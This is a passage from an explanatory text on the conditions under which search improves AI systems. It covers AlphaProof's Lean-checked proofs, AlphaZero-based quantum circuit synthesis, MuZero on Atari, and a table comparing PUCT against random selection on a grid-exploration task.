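The same obstacles apply to AlphaProof, whose moves are also text. It reduces the number of continuations by treating a whole tactic as one move, sampling a limited number of tactics and discarding those that Lean rejects. Its value model also has a clearer task than DeepSeek's, because a completed proof shows exactly how many steps remained at each position. A bad estimate can waste search time, but Lean checks every proof, so a false one can't enter the training data. By contrast, checking only the final answer can reward a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number.

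Quantum circuit design has similar advantages. In *Unitary Synthesis with AlphaZero via Dynamic Circuits*, Valcarce, Grivet and Sangouard (2025) trained a program to build circuits from a short list of gates. It uses a learned prior and runs 200 simulations for each gate it adds. A matrix calculation checks whether the circuit performs the required operation. Successes would be rare if training began with long circuits, so the program started with short targets and moved on to longer ones. For almost all the standard operations tested, the trained program found circuits within seconds that use the fewest possible T gates, which are especially resource-intensive.

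These cases suggest that search helps most when a program can check the outcome, estimate the value of unfinished work reliably and choose among a manageable number of distinct moves. Search may help less when only some of these conditions hold. Atari games have few actions and a clear score, but longer searches helped MuZero little there, possibly because its model of the game was inaccurate. In the code-generation test, the tree was small, but the tests were unreliable and the candidate programs were often nearly identical.

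### PUCT against random selection

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery*, measured how much the selection rule contributes by replacing it and leaving the rest of the search unchanged. Their test problem is a four-dimensional grid with 4,096 states, where the program has to find 16 separate areas of high reward. The prior comes from a network that trains as the program explores. The program draws moves at random, with probabilities that rise with their PUCT scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring move. The table shows how many states it visited, counting repeats, before it found a given number of these areas.

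| Selection rule | 4 areas | 8 areas | 16 areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT | 4,816 | 9,616 | 20,816 |
| Random | 5,734 | 13,645 | 30,754 |
| PUCT without the exploration bonus | 6,416 | 19,216 | 49,616 |

PUCT found all 16 areas with about a third fewer visits than random selection. Without the bonus, the search was slower than random selection. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to unreliable early values, which drew the search back to the same places. Removing the bonus removes both the prior and the visit counts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the prior. A test with a flat prior could separate their effects.
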